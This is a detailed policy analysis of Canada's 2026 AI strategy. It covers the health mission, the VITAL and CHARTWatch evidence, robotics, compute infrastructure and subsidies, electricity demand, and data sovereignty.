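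Bert Blundon, president of the National Union of Public and General Employees, said the strategy lacked the "strong legislation and regulation" needed to protect people (NUPGE, *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy*, 2026). During the consultation, the Canadian Union of Public Employees had asked for retraining, an AI observatory and Employment Insurance support for displaced workers (CUPE, 2025). Signal49's economists also recommend stronger Employment Insurance, along with cheaper training and fewer barriers between provinces. The strategy's key actions don't mention Employment Insurance. This seems like its most serious omission for workers, since benefits would help even those whom retraining doesn't.

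Economists disagree about the strategy as a whole. Naglie (2026), writing for the C.D. Howe Institute, considers its diagnosis right but warns that it could turn into subsidies if the government executes it badly. Mertins-Kirkwood (2026), in *All in at the AI casino*, published by the left-leaning Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, argues that Ottawa is betting everything on an AI future that may never exist. "Everything" is an exaggeration for $2.36 billion in new money, and AI's abilities are no longer very hypothetical. It is much less certain that Canadian workers will share in the gains.

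Solomon calls AI for All a "pro-worker job strategy". When CTV pressed him on job losses, he acknowledged that AI can be "disruptive" and pointed to training. *Ottawa to enlist advisors on AI’s impact on workers* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that he had announced plans in May for an AI labour advisory group. By June he had set up the group, which will meet with him at least twice a year.

At the June committee hearing, Bloc Québécois MP Gabriel Ste-Marie asked whether the strategy had provisions to protect workers who use AI. Québec's labour minister had released a guide that day on preventing the use of AI to monitor or replace workers. Solomon cited training, the labour council and the rules for AI inside the federal government, but did not cite any protection for workers in private companies.

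## Which industries come first, and what do health care and robotics get?

ISED names five priority sectors, but only health care gets dedicated new money: $400 million, or 17 percent of the strategy's new funding. Robotics is listed fifth, together with manufacturing, and gets no dedicated money or program.

The health spending looks sensible overall, because researchers struggle to use hospital data across provincial borders and no private company can fix that alone. But the strategy sets no measurable target for its health mission, and the evidence for ISED's showcase, a hospital warning system called CHARTWatch, is much weaker than the strategy suggests.

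### The five priority sectors

| Sector | ISED's reason | Example from the strategy or Carney's speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health and life sciences | Strong research, a universal health system and a growing industry | CHARTWatch |
| Energy and natural resources | Large energy production and critical mineral reserves that allies depend on | Amii's training for energy workers |
| Transportation | A huge country that depends on trade needs better logistics, autonomous systems and maintenance | Traffic lights in Peterborough, Ontario, with 40 percent fewer vehicle delays |
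| Agriculture | One of the world's top exporters could raise yields and reduce environmental damage | Soil maps from Croptimistic, a Saskatoon company |
| Manufacturing and robotics | Labour shortages, and pressure to bring production back from abroad | Maya HTT's factory systems |

ISED says Canada's scientific, economic and industrial strengths converge in these sectors. That is true of health, energy and agriculture, but the reasons for including both transportation and the manufacturing and robotics sector are mostly about what Canada needs. The difference matters for policy because a strong industry may mainly need capital and foreign customers, while a country short of automation has to get its factories to buy more of it.

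The five priority sectors cover so much of the economy that they do little to narrow the strategy's focus. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) added government services to the list and counted robotics separately from manufacturing. ISED wants sector investments to favour dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses, in line with the government's Defence Industrial Strategy.

ISED reports that by 2025 more than 80 percent of Canada's largest farms were using at least one digital agriculture tool or planning to adopt one. But Statistics Canada put the rate of AI use in agriculture and related industries at only 4.5 percent. Both figures can be right, since many digital tools contain no AI and most farms aren't large.

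Some of the examples are also forecasts. The Vancouver company EarthDaily has a platform that uses satellite images and drones against invasive species. ISED writes that it can raise crop yield and quality by up to 50 percent "when deployed at scale", a possible maximum that farmers haven't reached yet.

### How is an AI mission supposed to work?

In an AI mission, the government picks a public problem, sets a measurable target and brings together money, talent and partners to meet it. ISED argues that Canadian AI often stalls between the laboratory and everyday use because nobody connects the researchers, companies and institutions working on the same problem. Participants in a mission are supposed to share infrastructure and attract private investment, and Canadian companies are supposed to develop products they can sell elsewhere.

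The first mission has $200 million to improve health care. In the launch speech, the Prime Minister said the health sector would drive the projects, which could shorten emergency room waits, improve access to primary care, reduce physicians' paperwork and improve surgical methods. ISED says they could also prevent avoidable visits.

These are very different problems, and the strategy doesn't choose between them. It also doesn't set a target, such as cutting the average emergency room wait by a certain number of hours. This is surprising, because ISED itself considers clear, measurable targets essential to a mission. Targets could still follow as the government selects projects, but without them the mission would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary grant program.

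The $200 million is also small, about 0.05 percent of the roughly $400 billion Canada spends on health care each year. It can pay for trials and software, but it can't do much about a shortage of nurses or family doctors. The provinces run the health systems, so they would have to adopt any successful tool and keep paying for it after the federal money runs out.

One good candidate is Jenkins, an open-source AI scribe that Amii researcher Ross Mitchell created and hundreds of emergency physicians in Alberta already use. It drafts notes that doctors would otherwise have to type. ISED reports that physicians with Jenkins see up to 20 percent more patients per shift. That is the best result and the average is lower, but even 5 percent would be valuable for such a cheap tool. Jenkins doesn't need a national database, and hospitals can easily count patients per shift. They should also measure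 waiting times, which won't fall much if the bottleneck is a lack of beds.

Carney argued for AI in hospitals by pointing out that nearly three-quarters of EU countries already use AI-assisted diagnostics. This is a weak benchmark for Canada, because a country that uses AI in a few hospitals could count the same as one that uses it in all of them.

### The Health Sector Data Space and VITAL

The other $200 million for health is split equally between two data projects. One of them, the Health Sector Data Space, is a partnership with the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI), which collects national health statistics. It will link standardized datasets for clinical trials, research on health services and measuring how well those services perform. ISED doesn't list the datasets or give a launch date.

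VITAL, a network for near-real-time hospital data, is further along. It is based at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, where its founders, Fahad Razak and Amol Verma, are physicians. The Government of Canada (2026) formally announced VITAL's $100 million on 23 June, less than three weeks after the strategy came out.

ISED lists VITAL's $100 million under a different pillar from the health mission's $200 million, and the June release doesn't mention missions. Some accounts still treat VITAL as part of the health mission. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Canada's AI Strategy*, for example, calls it the AI Missions Program's first announcement. If the government counted VITAL towards the mission, the health total would fall to $300 million.

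VITAL keeps hospitals' records under the control of their own province, with names and other direct identifiers removed, instead of putting them all into one national database. A researcher can send an analysis or an AI model to each provincial data hub, which runs it on local records and returns the results for the network to combine. This approach, called federated analysis, lets a researcher in Halifax study patients in Calgary without receiving their files.

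The platform builds on existing systems. In Ontario it extends GEMINI, which Razak and Verma also lead. GEMINI has collected data since 2014 and contributed to more than 190 studies, according to *$100-million awarded to health data platform founded by St. Michael’s Hospital physicians* (2026), published by Unity Health Toronto, which runs St. Michael's. Alberta contributes data from Connect Care, the electronic record system for all its hospitals, and Québec has a research network that has used real-time records from eight hospitals.

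Sources disagree about how much of this is running. The federal release says VITAL's first phase "connects" 160 hospitals in the three provinces, but Unity Health writes that the phase will connect them and expects to spend the next five years completing the infrastructure. Unity Health's account is probably more accurate, since GEMINI covers just over 40 hospitals. The 160 hospitals are about 15 percent of the 1,087 in Canada counted by the Canadian Science Policy Centre, but they serve over 20 million Canadians, or about half the population.

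The plans for expansion vary too. ISED promises five additional provinces, while Canadian Healthcare Technology's *St. Mike’s research platform to expand across Canada* (2026) reported eight more. Only seven provinces are outside the first three, so the eight must include territories or provinces that had already joined. All seven except Saskatchewan have expressed interest, as have the Northwest Territories, but each province still has to agree on privacy rules and prepare its data.

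VITAL has more than $210 million in total from federal, provincial and institutional sources. The federal government had already committed up to $30 million through its compute strategy and $24.5 million through the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research facilities. The new $100 million brings the federal share to nearly three-quarters.

Finding patients for clinical trials may be one of VITAL's most useful applications. Fewer than 5 percent of cancer patients take part in trials, although 70 percent say they would like to, according to Unity Health. Most Canadian hospitals have no system for finding suitable patients. A network that can search current records could find them while they are still in treatment, which isn't possible with older datasets.

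The platform also includes an Indigenous-governed stream, developed with the Indigenous Primary Health Care Council and Seventh Generation Midwives Toronto. It will link records from Indigenous primary care organizations to hospital data, and Indigenous bodies will keep control of the information. This is more concrete than the strategy's commitment to Indigenous self-determination over AI, because it gives specific organizations authority over specific data.

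ISED calls VITAL's early results promising, but the evidence it gives is AI tools that predict heart disease and detect sepsis in several provinces, and more than 80 Canadian companies that work with health data and AI. It doesn't say that any of them used VITAL. GEMINI's record of published research is a better reason for confidence.

Canada's earlier attempts to connect health records are a reason for caution. The Canadian Science Policy Centre points out that the federally funded Canada Health Infoway has received more than $2.4 billion since 2001, yet the country still has no electronic health record that works across provinces. Infoway's electronic prescription service, PrescribeIT, closed in 2026 after using nearly $300 million of public money. VITAL's task is easier because a research network can tolerate delays and missing records that would be dangerous in a doctor's office, but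 it still has to reconcile hospital systems that record the same test in different ways.

### Will the data stay private?

Keeping records in each province reduces the risk of one enormous leak but doesn't guarantee privacy. University of British Columbia researchers Dean Regier and Bret Nestor describe the remaining risks in Canada Healthwatch's *Health data sharing across provinces is the cornerstone of the government’s new AI strategy* (2026).

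One is that someone could identify the person in a nameless record by matching it to other information. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed more than 25 years ago that city, sex and date of birth were enough to identify about half of people. Each new data breach makes such matching easier. Regier and Nestor give the example of Alberta's voter registry, where a breach exposed the names, addresses and contact details of nearly three million people. The registry contained no health data, but the exposed details could help someone put names to health records from elsewhere.

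The other risk comes from moving AI models, instead of records, between provinces. A model can memorize parts of its training data, and researchers have reconstructed such data from a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Sending a model to another province can therefore expose some of the records it was trained on.

Regier and Nestor support sharing health data and don't claim that anyone has broken into VITAL. They want provinces to require independent tests against privacy attacks before joining, and to repeat the tests as new attacks appear. This seems like a modest request for a $210 million project. VITAL's advisory committee includes David Loukidelis, a former British Columbia privacy commissioner, and Alies Maybee, a patient representative (Unity Health Toronto, 2026), but their advice doesn't replace a published test. Foreign governments' access to Canadian data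 is a separate problem.

### Does CHARTWatch prevent deaths?

CHARTWatch is the strategy's most impressive health example. ISED writes that unexpected deaths on a ward at St. Michael's dropped by 26 percent after the hospital began using it. The figure comes from a September 2024 study by Verma and colleagues in the Canadian Medical Association Journal. The result is encouraging, but the study can't show that CHARTWatch caused the drop.

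CHARTWatch monitors more than 100 items in a patient's electronic record, including medical history and current condition, and how they change over time. When it classifies a patient as high-risk, it alerts the team. Senior staff assess the patient right away, and nurses check on the patient every one to two hours, according to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024). The study therefore tested the alerts and the extra care together.

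Verma and colleagues compared 9,626 patients on the general internal medicine ward before CHARTWatch was introduced (November 2016 to June 2020) with 4,023 patients there afterward (November 2020 to June 2022). They also looked at 8,470 patients in cardiology, respirology and nephrology (kidney care), where staff didn't use the system. A scoping review of AI in nursing, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, classifies this as a controlled before-and-after study, a design without random assignment.

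The study left out palliative patients, whose deaths staff expected, and patients with COVID-19 or influenza. The results below come from a critical review by The Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine (2024), a medical podcast.

| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General medicine, with CHARTWatch | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) |
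| Other wards, without CHARTWatch | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28) |

A relative risk of 0.74 means the risk of death was 26 percent lower, after adjusting for measured differences between the patients. In absolute terms, it fell by half a percentage point, which is about 20 fewer deaths among the 4,023 patients, or roughly one a month. The confidence interval is wide, ranging from a 45 percent reduction to no change.

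The result looks weaker against the comparison wards, where deaths also fell, by 0.2 percentage points, without CHARTWatch. Subtracting that decline leaves a difference of 0.3 points, or about 12 fewer deaths instead of 20. Relative to the change in the other wards, the CHARTWatch ward had about 17 percent fewer deaths. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the uncertainty ranges from roughly 48 percent fewer deaths to 32 percent more, so the comparison is too imprecise to show whether CHARTWatch helped.

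The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Before CHARTWatch, 17 percent of general medicine patients reached the high-risk group, compared with 12 percent afterwards. Staff can only respond to an alert once it arrives, so the system is unlikely to have caused this drop, and the later patients may have been healthier.

The whole period with CHARTWatch fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, and excluding COVID-19 patients doesn't remove the pandemic's effects on staffing or on who came to hospital. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching the results. The Skeptics' Guide calculated that reclassifying just seven patients would have made the result statistically insignificant.

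Four of the study's authors, including Verma, co-invented CHARTWatch, which the start-up Signal1 acquired. Those authors could later receive minority stakes in the company. They disclosed this interest, which doesn't invalidate the findings but is a good reason to want an independent replication. The podcast, whose guest, Michael Page, directs AI commercialization at Unity Health, broadly agreed with the study's cautious conclusion that CHARTWatch was "associated with" fewer deaths.

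ISED is less cautious. It presents CHARTWatch under the heading "AI in the emergency room", although the study covered patients on an ordinary ward. The Skeptics' Guide warned that emergency departments would need their own randomized trial at several hospitals. ISED also credits the system with lower costs, which weren't among the outcomes in that review. It calls the system a model for hospitals across the country, but a study of one ward in one teaching hospital can't support that claim.

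CHARTWatch would probably still be worth the price if it prevented even a few deaths a year at each hospital. The obvious next step is a trial that introduces the system at different hospitals in random order. VITAL could make the trial much cheaper by collecting the data automatically.

Unity Health is running a larger trial of another tool, which predicts delirium, in 15,000 patients at 13 hospitals. Delirium is severe confusion, and it affects about one in four adults hospitalized with medical or surgical problems. Up to 40 percent of cases are preventable, so a tool that helps nurses focus on the patients most at risk could help a lot. The results should be more informative than another study of a single ward, especially if the trial has a good comparison group.

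### What does robotics get?

ISED makes the case for robotics in one sentence of the strategy, writing that labour shortages and reshoring (bringing production back from abroad) make industrial AI and robotics essential to advanced manufacturing and defence production. The strategy doesn't include a robotics program, a robotics budget or a target for the number of robots in Canadian factories.

Manufacturers can be short of welders or machinists even when unemployment is rising, and robots could do some of that work. But ISED cites labour shortages without identifying the occupations affected, so it is hard to tell where robots would fill vacancies and where they would replace people who want the jobs.

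ISED groups "physical AI", which includes robots and other AI-controlled machines, with ordinary AI applications. It calls physical AI an emerging area where Canada needs more firms and adoption. Of the three companies it names in this group, only Vancouver's Sanctuary AI, known for humanoid robots, is in robotics. Clio makes software for law firms, and Ada automates customer service. The strategy doesn't mention Waabi, a Toronto developer of self-driving trucks, even though autonomous systems are part of ISED's case for transportation.

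The main industrial success story is Maya HTT's 17 percent rise in production-line output. ISED counts more than 200 "industrial and physical AI deployments" by the company but doesn't say how many involve robots. Software that schedules production or spots defects can also speed up a line. ISED gives no source for the 17 percent, no time period and no comparison with similar factories, so the evidence is weaker than even the CHARTWatch study's.

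ISED writes that Japan "offers opportunities" in robotics, semiconductors, industrial AI and quantum computing through a joint economic committee. Japan is a sensible partner because it is one of the world's leading makers of industrial robots, but the strategy doesn't name a joint project, a company or a sum of money.

Robotics companies and their customers can still use the general programs, such as LIFT loans and the Canadian Tech Growth Fund. But these are also open to other AI companies. A robot maker often needs more money and time than a software firm before it has anything to sell, because it has to buy parts, build prototypes and test them safely around people.

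Li and Liu found that firms with advanced robotics were more likely to adopt AI, though this doesn't prove that one leads to the other. If automation does prepare a factory for AI, a robotics program could also help meet the strategy's 60 percent adoption target.

### Why does health come first?

There are good reasons to put public money into health data before robots. Public bodies hold the health records, and companies can't link them without the provinces' agreement. By contrast, a factory owner who expects a robot to pay for itself can buy one without waiting for the federal government. Health care also had a project ready to fund, since VITAL's founders had been running GEMINI for more than a decade.

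Health care also suits the government's message about trust. Shorter waits would benefit nearly everyone, whereas a robotics program would raise questions about which workers the robots will replace. ISED doesn't give this as a reason, but someone planning a "pro-worker" strategy probably thought of it.

The choice fits less well with the strategy's GDP target. Faster production lines would raise measured GDP fairly directly, but better public health care often wouldn't, because statisticians find it hard to put a price on services that patients don't pay for. The health mission can therefore help patients a lot without bringing Canada much closer to the target.

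Robotics may also have to wait a while for its own mission. ISED says more missions will follow in other priority sectors, and Carney said the government would soon look for similar projects in energy, agriculture and transportation. Manufacturing and robotics was the only priority sector he left out.

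## How will Canada get computing power of its own?

The government plans to build a public supercomputer, help Canadian companies finance large data centres, and pay up to 80 percent of smaller AI firms' computing bills. By early December 2026 the subsidy for smaller firms had made the most visible progress, with more than $118 million committed to 89 companies.

The large data centres would cover only about 15 percent of the compute that ISED expects commercial users to need by 2030. Much of that need seems to come from customers abroad, which makes the shortfall less alarming. Electricity is a tougher constraint, and Canada will depend on imported chips no matter who owns the data centres.

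### Who owns Canada's AI data centres?

ISED says Canada's AI data centres and cloud services are largely foreign-owned and controlled, but doesn't break them down by owner. The main foreign owners are hyperscalers, the few very large, mostly American companies that rent out cloud computing worldwide. In Policy Options, Guillaume Beaumier and Hubert Cadieux count nine Canadian "cloud regions", areas where a hyperscaler runs one or more data centres. Only one had Nvidia's latest AI chips, compared with 18 regions in the United States.

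*Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure* (Shandal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Canada has about 300 megawatts (MW) of AI data-centre capacity. Most of its authors work for Boston Consulting Group, but one runs the electricity company Capital Power and another runs a private equity firm, so some of them could profit from the building boom they recommend.

Canada is in a better position on some parts of AI infrastructure than others:

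- **Power:** More than 83 percent of Canada's electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources, but ISED acknowledges that little is available for large AI projects today.
- **Buildings:** Canadian companies such as Bell, TELUS and eStruxture already build and run data centres, although on a much smaller scale than the hyperscalers.
- **Cloud services:** These include the software that lets customers rent computers, store data and run models. ISED considers Canadian-controlled cloud especially underdeveloped. A customer used to Amazon's databases and security tools won't switch for a building full of chips alone.
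- **Chips:** Factories abroad make nearly all the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models.

The strategy won't give Canada its own supply of AI chips. ISED wants to strengthen chip design and manufacturing, building on the planned spin-off of a federal photonics plant. But photonic chips, which use light to move data, help connect GPUs and don't replace them. Shandal and colleagues think Canada is unlikely to make its own AI chips, noting that Germany's attempt to attract an advanced chip industry collapsed despite nearly €10 billion in subsidies.

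### How much compute does Canada need?

ISED cites an unnamed analysis estimating that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. Shandal and colleagues estimate that Canadian users will need only 1.3 GW.

These estimates are easier to reconcile when both include exports. ISED expects much of the 5.5 GW to come from hyperscalers that serve both Canadian and foreign customers. Shandal and colleagues count exports separately, at 1.7 to 6.7 GW, which would bring their total to between 3 and 8 GW.

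The table compares the main projects with ISED's 5.5 GW. The electricity figures assume that the data centres run at full load all year.

| Capacity | Share of 5.5 GW | Electricity per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TELUS cluster in British Columbia by 2032 (150 MW) | 3% | 1.3 TWh |
| Federal partnerships by 2030 (850 MW) | 15% | 7.4 TWh |
| Bell's planned Saskatchewan site (1.2 GW) | 22% | 10.5 TWh |
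| Federal partnerships, if expanded (2.3 GW) | 42% | 20.1 TWh |

The partnerships' 850 MW would be 65 percent of the 1.3 GW that Canadian users may need. That would be a substantial domestic supply, provided the operators don't sell most of it abroad.

The Canadian partnerships' combined 850 MW would still be small by world standards. Shandal and colleagues expect global demand for generative AI computing to reach almost 120 GW by 2030, and 850 MW is 0.7 percent of that. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about 1.2 GW, so the partnerships together would be about 70 percent as large as that one site. They could run AI services for many businesses, but a Canadian lab sharing them with other customers couldn't match the computing power of the largest American labs.

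### The public supercomputer

The supercomputer is mainly for researchers, but companies will get some access. ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* offers about $890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27, to design, build and operate it. Only Canadian universities, colleges and non-profits can lead an application, though companies can join as partners. A separate service will train users and help them with their data. This help could matter almost as much as the hardware, because many researchers have never run software on thousands of chips at once.

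Progress has been slow. The government announced the funding for computing power in Budget 2024 and asked for statements of interest, including from companies, in February 2025, according to the computing specialist Lockwood. Full applications closed on 1 June 2026, three days before the strategy came out. ISED's program page doesn't name a winner.

Shandal and colleagues estimate that 3.5 to 4 GW of data centres would cost $80 billion to $110 billion, or roughly $25 million per MW. At that price, the machine's $890 million budget would buy about 35 MW. Its actual capacity would be lower, because the budget also has to cover years of operation.

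That might be enough for a "world-leading" public machine by today's standards. El Capitan, the US government computer that led the world rankings in 2025, draws about 30 MW. By 2031 the standard will probably be higher, and commercial AI sites are already far larger.

Researchers may get some help sooner. The *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* sets aside up to $200 million to expand existing public systems and includes a smaller secure facility for government and industry research. On 30 October 2026, the government announced that Canada would join Europe's supercomputer program (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Depending on the terms, this could give Canadians time on large machines years before their own is ready.

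### The large data centres

The AI Compute Challenge offers up to $700 million for commercial AI data centres. Companies, consortia and partnerships between universities and industry can propose projects. ISED wants affordable computing, sustainable designs and benefits for Canadian AI companies.

In December 2024 the government promised Cohere, a Canadian AI company, up to $240 million from the compute strategy to use a new data centre in Canada. Cohere's partner was CoreWeave, an American company, so the deal supported Cohere and computing in Canada, but not Canadian ownership of the data centre.

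The larger partnerships use a different process. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invited Canadian firms and consortia to propose sites with more than 100 MW of planned capacity. Officials favour projects with Indigenous participation, Canadian suppliers, a low environmental impact and a clear path to completion. They also consider who owns and controls the site and where the data is stored, according to the law firm Torys (2026). Successful applicants can sign a memorandum of understanding with the government, which then explores how to support the project.

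The clearest example so far is the telecom company TELUS. The Government of Canada (2026) announced on 11 May that it was advancing work with TELUS under this process. The company is expanding its data centre in Kamloops, British Columbia, and developing two more in Vancouver, starting with 85 MW of power from BC Hydro, according to ReNew Canada's *Feds and TELUS advance work to build sovereign AI infrastructure*.

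Vancouver Tech Journal reported that the cluster is supposed to reach 150 MW and more than 60,000 Nvidia GPUs by 2032. The journal expected the Kamloops expansion and the first Vancouver site to open by the end of 2026. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reported that the other Vancouver site will follow in 2029. It also reported that Ottawa had committed no money to the construction, so it is hard to tell how much the federal agreement adds to what TELUS would have built anyway.

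Bell has larger plans, and its 1.2 GW data centre near Regina was under construction by July (Hemmadi, 2026, *Inside Bell’s all-Canadian plan to power the country’s AI future*). The strategy doesn't name the projects that make up its 850 MW, so it isn't clear whether Bell's site is one of them.

Announced capacity can also take a long time to build. In 2025, Bell promised more than 500 MW at six sites in British Columbia, Green Street News reported. Bell says the first facility in its network has 7 MW and its site in Merritt, British Columbia, will have 13 MW in two phases. In Manitoba, the company is turning a former protein plant into a 14 MW data centre.

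### The 500 MW guarantee

Budget 2026 also addresses the risk that new data centres may not have room for Canadian startups. Developers need long-term customers before banks will lend them the money to build, so they would rather sign a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating than a startup that might not exist in five years. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab told BetaKit, "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price."

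The government wants to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 MW of computing capacity through backstops and offtake agreements, according to BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). In an offtake agreement, a buyer agrees in advance to buy computing. A backstop would cover the developer if the companies didn't buy what they had promised to. The government might pool many small companies, so that a project wouldn't fail if a few of them did. Sean Mullin, who helped design the $2 billion compute strategy, called the target reasonable and said 500 MW may be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

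A backstop could cost the government nothing while compute is scarce. But if demand for AI collapsed, the government would owe money for unused capacity just as that capacity was losing its value. The outcome will depend on the backstop's terms and on whether the government carries it out. An earlier plan to provide $15 billion in loans and equity for data centres never launched, according to The Logic.

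### How does the Compute Access Fund work?

The fund pays part of what smaller companies spend on cloud computing to develop, train or run their AI. To qualify, a company must:

- be incorporated in Canada and have fewer than 500 employees
- develop AI products or services and have a plan to commercialize them
- have revenue or have raised Series A financing, usually a startup's first large investment round
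- have a computing contract in place

An extra $700 million brought the AI Compute Access Fund to $1 billion, and a new phase opened on 26 November 2026. Projects can include $100,000 to $5 million in computing costs. The fund now covers up to 80 percent of the bill from a Canadian-owned provider and up to 50 percent from others, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund* (2026). A business such as a bakery that uses a chatbot doesn't qualify, so the fund does little directly to help meet the target of 60 percent business adoption.

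The old rules defined "Canadian" much more loosely. ISED's *Program Guide* (2025) offered two-thirds of the cost for any provider, including multinationals, that had a Canadian company and data centres in Canada. A large American cloud provider's data centre in Montréal could get the higher rate.

A company with a $1 million bill from that data centre would have paid about $333,000 under the old rules. It now pays $500,000, or $200,000 if it buys the same amount of computing from a Canadian-owned provider. The $300,000 difference is a strong incentive to switch, which makes the new rules a clear improvement if the goal is Canadian control.

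But it could also be expensive. A Canadian-owned provider could charge 2.5 times as much as a foreign one without its customer paying more. If it did, the government would pay $2 million of a $2.5 million bill, instead of $500,000 of a $1 million bill, for the same computing. ISED could limit this by capping the price per GPU-hour or publishing what recipients pay.

The first phase reimbursed companies only after they had paid their bills, which is difficult for a startup with little cash. Some companies might also have to repay the money if their projects didn't show strong benefits to Canada.

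ISED has been slow to choose recipients. It aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days after the first call closed on 31 July 2025, or by about early December. The second batch of awards came almost a year later, with more than $52 million for 45 companies. They include Solink, which makes surveillance technology, myStoria, a virtual health platform, and Ultimarii, which makes AI for regulatory work.

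The AI Compute Access Fund has about $880 million left and runs until March 2030, according to *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026). To commit the rest by then, ISED would have to do so almost four times as fast as it has since the fund opened in March 2025. The first new call for applications is only for health and life sciences companies, which have until 4 January 2027 to apply, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

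### Is there enough electricity?

At full load, the 850 MW of data centres would use about 7.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That is about 5 percent of Ontario's annual electricity use, but 30 percent of Saskatchewan's. It is also almost one and a half times the expected output of Site C, British Columbia's new $16 billion hydroelectric dam. At 70 percent of capacity, the data centres would use roughly as much electricity as Site C is expected to produce.

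For new data centres, the location of grid capacity matters more than the national total. Data Center Frontier's *Powering Canada's AI Future* finds that capacity is scarce where developers most want to build. A data centre can be ready in a couple of years, while dams and transmission lines often take a decade. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) promises to double the electricity grid, but the target date in the national electricity strategy is 2050, two decades after the compute target.

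The provinces also control most of the electricity system, so an agreement with Ottawa doesn't guarantee a grid connection. Québec's government decides who gets blocks of 5 MW or more, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Beaumier and Cadieux report that Hydro-Québec has doubled its rates for data centres. British Columbia makes projects compete for power, offering 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres over two years.

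Alberta had more than 10 GW of proposed data centres waiting for grid connections in March 2025, according to the Canadian Climate Institute's *Is there a smart way to integrate artificial intelligence data centres into Canada’s electricity grids?* Many of them will never be built, but even a fraction would add a large load to the grid.

Developers in a hurry may turn to gas. In *Canada’s AI and electricity strategies can—and should—be mutually reinforcing*, the Canadian Climate Institute warns that this could lock in emissions for years. If efficient gas plants supplied the full 7.4 TWh without carbon capture, they would emit about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.4 percent of Canada's emissions. But the institute also argues that data centres could help pay for a bigger, cleaner grid if governments set the right terms.

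### What about water and the neighbours?

One of Canada's advantages is its cold weather, which reduces the need to cool data centres. Their water use still depends on design and location. A closed cooling system can recycle most of its water, while evaporative cooling can strain the local supply during a drought. A town could therefore learn very little about its own risk from a national average of water use.

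Twenty-three organisations, including Anthropic, Bell, Cohere, Google and Meta, signed a federal accord in September 2026 promising that their data centres wouldn't raise power prices or waste water (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*). The promise on prices will be hard to verify, because many things affect electricity rates. Provincial regulators could do more by making data centres pay for the power lines and plants they need.

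In an Angus Reid poll of about 1,800 people, 46 percent agreed that Canada needs its own AI infrastructure to maintain sovereignty, but 68 percent said they would oppose a large AI data centre near their home, Global News reported. Energy and environmental concerns were among the main reasons for opposition. In Saskatchewan, authorities approved an AI data centre despite local protests.

The permanent jobs at data centres are unlikely to win many people over. Shandal and colleagues, who favour a large expansion, acknowledge that data centres need few workers once they are running. Beaumier and Cadieux agree, and add that most of the profits go to the American companies that dominate chips, cloud services and advanced models.

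### Should taxpayers pay for compute?

The case for public money is strongest for research. Universities can't outbid AI companies for scarce chips, and the benefits of their discoveries often go to other people. Beaumier and Cadieux want the government to shift more of its compute budget to public infrastructure for non-commercial uses, with electricity reserved for it. Hospitals and public agencies could also use this infrastructure for work that may never be profitable.

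Canadian-controlled compute could also serve as insurance, since even a modest amount could keep essential services running if a foreign government or company cut off access. Officials would need to decide in advance which services would get priority, and the strategy doesn't explain how they would do that.

Many other countries are making similar investments. Data centres, supercomputers and other infrastructure account for 59 percent of the government-backed AI projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The idea is popular, but that doesn't mean the projects are good value, and more buyers will make chips harder to get.

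One of the best arguments against spending so much is that AI hardware loses value quickly. The amount of computing a dollar buys has roughly doubled every two to three years. If that continues, matching a machine bought today could cost about a quarter as much in five years. The government can reduce this risk by buying the supercomputer's chips in stages, and ISED asks applicants to plan for modular expansion. Buildings and power connections keep their value much longer.

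Startups struggle to find compute, so idle capacity is less of a worry for now, but it could become one if all the announced projects go ahead. Shandal and colleagues count 3.5 to 4 GW of planned capacity, about three times what they expect Canadian users to need in 2030. More AI adoption wouldn't necessarily use the extra capacity, because a business that subscribes to a foreign chatbot may be using computers in another country.

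These plans also weaken the case for subsidizing construction, since private companies already want to build. Public money would probably do more good by securing access for researchers and startups than by adding capacity. The 500 MW guarantee could secure that access fairly cheaply if it gives Canadian companies firm rights to the capacity and makes developers share the losses when demand falls short.

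## Can Canadian data be kept under Canadian control?

Some Canadian data can be kept under Canadian control, at added expense. A US court can order an American company to hand over files from a server in Montréal, so storing data in Canada isn't enough. The federal government can put its most sensitive data largely out of reach of American courts by running its own data centres or hiring companies with no US business.

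Carney warned that AI "could be weaponised against us" if Canada keeps depending on technology it doesn't own, according to Global Government Forum. ISED's standard is that no foreign government should be able to cut off the service, but most federal programs so far apply an easier test.

### What does "sovereign" mean?

Suppose a Montréal hospital stores its patient records in a local data centre run by an American cloud company. Because the records are in Canada, Canadian privacy law applies and Canadian courts can enforce it. If "sovereign" only means stored in Canada, the records already meet that definition and the hospital doesn't need to do anything more.

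If Canadian control means a Canadian-owned provider, the hospital has to move the records to a Canadian company. That keeps more of the money in the country and puts Canadians in charge of the service.

Moving the records to a Canadian company still may not put them beyond foreign law. If the company also has offices and customers in New York, a US court might have power over it too. Sovereignty in this strictest sense also means that no foreign government can have the service shut off. The US government could order an American provider to stop serving the hospital, which could then lose access to its records even if no one had copied them.

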